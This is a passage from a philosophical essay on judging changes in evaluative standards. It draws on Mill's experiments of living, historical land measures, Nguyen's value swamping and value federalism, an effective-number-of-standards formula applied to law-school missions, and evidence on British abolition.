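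A process test can't be independent of the changes in standards it judges. Kitcher tries to learn what makes a procedure good by studying cases that nearly everyone regards as progress, including the abolition of slavery. This is sensible, but it relies on judgements about results, which a process test was supposed to avoid. Scientists faced a similar circularity with the thermometer when they had to use an imperfect standard to find its faults, and they succeeded because they could keep making corrections.

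That suggests being suspicious of a change in procedure if it makes later mistakes harder to correct. Giving freed people a say in the terms of their work passes this test, because they could then point out what everyone else had missed. But an official whose meetings are counted can answer a complaint that nobody listened by citing the 40 on record, so counting meetings fails.

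## Testing a change by the variety of standards it leaves

The town that judged its schools by reading scores alone ended up with pupils who read well but hated books, and who may never complain. Suppose the next town still judged its schools partly by how many children read for pleasure. Parents from the first town who visited could see what their own schools lacked, and some would probably ask for it. If every town had switched to reading scores alone, nobody could make that comparison.

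This suggests that a change of standard is also suspect when it removes the rival standards people could use to criticise it, even if each person accepts the change freely. Marcus does little harm by applying to law schools in order of rank. But if nearly every applicant does the same, schools have little reason to offer anything the ranking doesn't measure, and Nguyen reports that most have dropped their distinctive missions. Later applicants will then find it harder to discover that they could have wanted something else.

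A change that fails this test is suspect, but not necessarily corrupt. It needs a better defence than people's satisfaction with it, because fewer people remain who could object.

### Mill's experiments of living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument for this kind of variety. Mill thought most of what people believe is at best half true, so nobody could settle in advance how everyone should live. He wanted "experiments of living", in which people try different ways of life at their own risk and find out in practice what each is worth. Elizabeth Anderson, in her Prindle Institute interview, gives a reason to prefer trials to careful thought alone. People often deliberate at length about a big decision and then regret it once they are living with the result.

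Part of Mill's case resembles Nguyen's argument from tailoring. Mill says a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that people differ more in their minds than in their feet. His other argument matters more for this test. He writes that a person usually first notices the faults of his own type by seeing how someone else differs from him. This applies even to people who are content with their standard, since they may have nothing else to make them question it.

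Mill also thought people had to defend variety early. He argued that once everyone is alike, they see any deviation as immoral or even monstrous, and soon become "unable to conceive diversity". If he is right, waiting for complaints is a poor way to find out whether a metric has gone too far.

Standards can keep changing without becoming more varied. Mill remarks that fashions in dress may change twice a year, provided everyone changes together. When *U.S. News* revised its formula in 2023, applicants who went by the ranking all got the same new idea of a good law school.

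Mill's historical evidence is much weaker than his reasoning. He credits Europe's progress to the differences between its nations and classes, and claims that China had stood still for thousands of years because it made its people alike. But China had changed a great deal in that time, and it differed from Europe in many other ways. Mill's point about how people notice their own faults doesn't depend on this comparison.

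### What the hide recorded and the acre left out

Measures of land are a simple example of how a criticism can disappear along with a standard. Porter (2015) writes in *Quantification in the History of the Social Sciences* that the use and meaning of numbers were thoroughly local before standardisation, and that measures still varied widely in the eighteenth century. One such measure was the English hide, whose size depended on how much land a family needed. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond Measure*, an excerpt from a history of measurement, describes a similar Irish unit, the collop, which was enough land to graze one cow.

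Suppose a family needs 20 acres in a fertile valley or 60 on a stony hillside, and a king gives each of his soldiers 30 acres. The king's records show that he treated them equally. Anyone who still thinks in hides, each being enough land to support one family, can explain what went wrong, because a soldier in the valley received 1.5 hides and one on the hill received 0.5. If everyone now thinks only in acres, the hill soldier will be just as hungry but will find it harder to explain why his grant was unfair, and officials may conclude that he is a bad farmer.

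But besides making records easy to compare, the acre frees officials from relying on local opinion about what a family needs. That opinion can be dishonest, as when an assessor lowers a friend's tax by calling a large farm a single hide. The acre also lets the hill soldier measure his plot with a rope and prove that he received only 28 acres. A standardised measure can therefore make some criticisms easier and others harder. People could also keep both units, using acres in the land register and hides to judge whether a grant is fair.

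The acre began as a practical local measure. Bosbury History Resource, a local history site, describes it as the area an ox could plough in a day, which must have depended on the soil. The site dates the acre's standardisation at 4,840 square yards to 1878.

### How a group can filter out its own standards

A king can impose a standard measure such as the acre, but members of a group can also lose their own standards without anyone imposing new ones. Nguyen calls this value swamping. An agent with rich or developing values takes part in a large-scale process that specifies some shared value, and that specification then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning. In value capture, by contrast, the specification comes from outside.

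His example is the humanities campaign at his university. Every department may have cared about creativity, he says, but the campaign left it out of its targets because it had no usable measure for it. The campaign left out a wider range of intellectual interests, which he also wanted, for the same reason. The departments had chosen the targets themselves, so the result would largely pass the tests of autonomy and process.

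A hypothetical vote among ten departments shows how such a loss can happen. Each department gives 10 points to an aim of its own, such as better ensemble playing in music, and 6 points to hiring more staff. It gives nothing to the other departments' own aims because it can't tell what success in them would look like. Hiring more staff gets 60 points and each of the other aims gets 10, so the group adopts every department's second choice and drops the ten aims they ranked first.

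This is a sensible result for a joint campaign, since the departments can campaign together only for something they all understand. It becomes a problem if the music department judges its own year by how many people it hired. Nguyen attributes the loss to scale, because the more varied the groups that must understand a target, the less it can include of what only one of them understands, even if they choose it fairly.

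### Which standards to share widely

Nguyen proposes value federalism as a remedy. Some values would be set on a large scale, some by smaller communities and some by individuals, much as a federal country has national, state and city laws. People would pursue large shared targets together without letting those targets take over the rest of life.

Vaccination shows why some targets have to be shared. Suppose each case of a disease infects four other people when nobody is immune. If people mix evenly, the disease will die out once more than three quarters of them are immune, because each case will infect fewer than one other person on average. In a town that settles for 60%, each case still infects an average of 1.6 people, and the outbreaks will reach its neighbours. But towns would gain very little by agreeing on what makes a good song, because one town's love of techno doesn't spoil the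 fiddle tunes another town loves.

Other standards suit a particular kind of place. Nguyen borrows an example from Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities. People in crowded cities learn to value privacy and avoid catching strangers' eyes, because social demands would otherwise overwhelm them. In a small town, it makes more sense to be ready to chat with anyone.

Nguyen leaves open who should decide which level a standard belongs to. Mill's principle that people should be free in matters that mainly concern themselves gives clear answers for vaccination and music, but schools are harder. Pupils who move and employers who hire nationally need qualifications they can compare, while each town could reasonably have its own idea of a good education. A ministry that already collects national test scores will probably find reasons to use them nationally. But if each town decides, outbreaks in the town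 with 60% vaccination can spread to other towns.

One answer is to require those who want a wider standard to show what harm would follow, or what cooperation would fail, without it. The people it would apply to should also be able to contest the decision. Even then, the comparison with law is imperfect, because no court will protect the music department's idea of a good year the way it can protect a state's powers by striking down a national law. The department is more likely to keep that idea if some of its money doesn't depend on the university's targets.

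### Counting the standards that remain

People who want to know how much variety has been lost could count the standards still in use, but a simple count would treat a rare standard the same as a common one. The effective number of standards takes their shares into account:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the group that uses standard $i$. The result is the number of equally common standards that would give the same concentration. The table applies the formula to an invented set of law schools, each with one main mission.

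| Shares of the missions | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 40%, 40%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.33 | 3.03 |

If the schools move from the first row to the second, all five missions remain, but the effective number of missions falls from 5 to about 1.5. The lower number describes the change reasonably well, since most applicants will now hear mainly about one mission.

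The effective number is much less useful for detecting the loss that matters most to this test. Between the second row and the third, three of the four minority missions disappear and the remaining one takes over their schools, yet the effective number hardly changes. One of the lost missions may have been the only one that called for judging a legal education by how well it prepared people for immigration work. A single school that still applies that standard could matter more for criticism than its small share suggests.

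The effective number also depends on how researchers classify the missions. The fourth row describes the same schools as the second, but with the dominant mission split into training for large firms and training for small ones. This split nearly doubles the effective number, although no school has changed. The formula also cannot show whether schools follow the missions they profess. Schools with five different mission statements may all use the same admissions policy, as in application capture.

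The effective number of standards is itself a metric. If an accreditor rewarded it, schools would have a reason to invent missions, and officials might come to value a high figure more than the criticism that variety makes possible. It is safer to use the number to decide which groups to examine more closely than to make it a target.

Even an accurate count of standards could include only thin ones. Suppose three magazines rank universities, one by citations, one by graduates' earnings and one by entrance test scores, and each has a third of the readers, so the effective number of standards is 3. Conflicting rankings may remind readers that each is incomplete, much as using several measures reduced surrogation in the accounting experiments. But a student who arrived bored by geometry and left loving it doesn't affect any of the three rankings. Readers also need some standards that aren't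 scores, such as the opinion of a teacher who knew her.

### When agreement is an improvement

Variety can protect bad standards. A hospital with a high death rate could defend its methods as a local tradition, and a shared way of counting deaths would rightly make that harder. If half a country accepts slavery and half condemns it, the effective number of standards is 2. If everyone comes to condemn it, the number falls to 1, but this change is clearly not corruption.

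Mill has two replies. He defended experiments of living only if they stopped "short of injury to others", which rules out slavery. He also objected to unity of opinion "unless resulting from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". On this view, variety is valuable partly because it helps people find better standards, so some of it should disappear when they succeed.

A society also doesn't need living slaveholders to keep its rejection of slavery open to criticism. As Anderson points out, slaveholders left many volumes in their own defence, and anyone can read these and see why the arguments fail. Love of reading is harder to preserve in writing, because a description of it may mean little to a pupil who has never felt it. She needs to meet people who still read for pleasure.

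### Telling argument from convenience

People converge by argument when they compare two standards and find a fault in one, and by convenience when the new standard is easier to use or explain, or pays better. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes a similar distinction for moral change. If a society changed its norms through learning, by reducing bias or trying out new ways of living, we have a reason to think the result is progress.

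Regnault persuaded scientists to prefer air thermometers by showing that mercury readings depended on the glass. School grades, by contrast, seem to have converged largely because a shared system was convenient. Nguyen cites a history by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that early American grading differed from school to school and served to encourage learning. Schools adopted standardised grades because administrators and employers could read them easily and students could take them to another school. Neither reason required evidence that pupils learned more. Convenience is a good reason to share a grading system, but it doesn't show that the grades measure what matters.

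When people keep to a standard despite heavy losses, that is a sign they did not converge on it for convenience. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, mostly in lost trade. About 5,000 Britons died, largely from disease. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. The British had expected other countries to follow them quickly, so their persistence is better evidence of commitment than their original decision in 1807.

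But people also make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so sacrifice alone can't show that anyone learned something. Kaufmann and Pape think a religious and political wish to reform British society drove the abolitionists more than concern for foreigners did. Tam argues in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong, and that the movement succeeded by making the slave trade a matter of national honour. If so, the campaign changed what people were willing to act on more than it changed their moral beliefs. Tam also objects to Anderson's account of abolition because enslaved people did not take part equally or directly in the British campaign.

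Convenience and argument can also work together to change a standard. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) examines about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade, along with votes and speeches in Parliament. Support for abolition was strongest among manufacturers. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave ownership, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests and 7% of those with titles. Titled members seem to have been no keener on abolition than merchants, though they should have been if only money mattered. Manufacturers also used more language about fairness and avoiding harm, even in speeches on other subjects. They had little to lose by opposing slavery, which may also have made them less biased judges of the arguments.

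Independent discovery would be stronger evidence of learning, because people who reach the same conclusion separately are less likely to share a mistake. Nearly all societies now condemn slavery, but they did not each reach that view independently. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that no lasting moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces that campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution. British coercion later led Brazil and Cuba to stop importing slaves.

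A discovery can be real even if people make it only once. The best evidence that slavery is wrong still comes from the people who fled it, whose choices did not depend on British honour or on what manufacturers could afford.

Researchers could check a metric in similar ways. They could ask whether people who have lived under both standards tend to move in one direction, and whether anyone gave up the old standard even though it meant a sacrifice. They could also remove the metric's advantage in convenience. Law school applicants, for example, can read a ranking in a minute, but may need weeks of visits and conversations to learn what each school is like. Researchers could give a random half of a large group of applicants a short, vivid account of what each school did best, alongside its rank. If those applicants spread out across different kinds of school while the others kept following the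 ranking, much of the earlier agreement probably came from how easy the ranking was to use. If they understood the alternatives and still chose by rank, it would be harder to attribute their choice to convenience, although some might still be thinking of what employers wanted.
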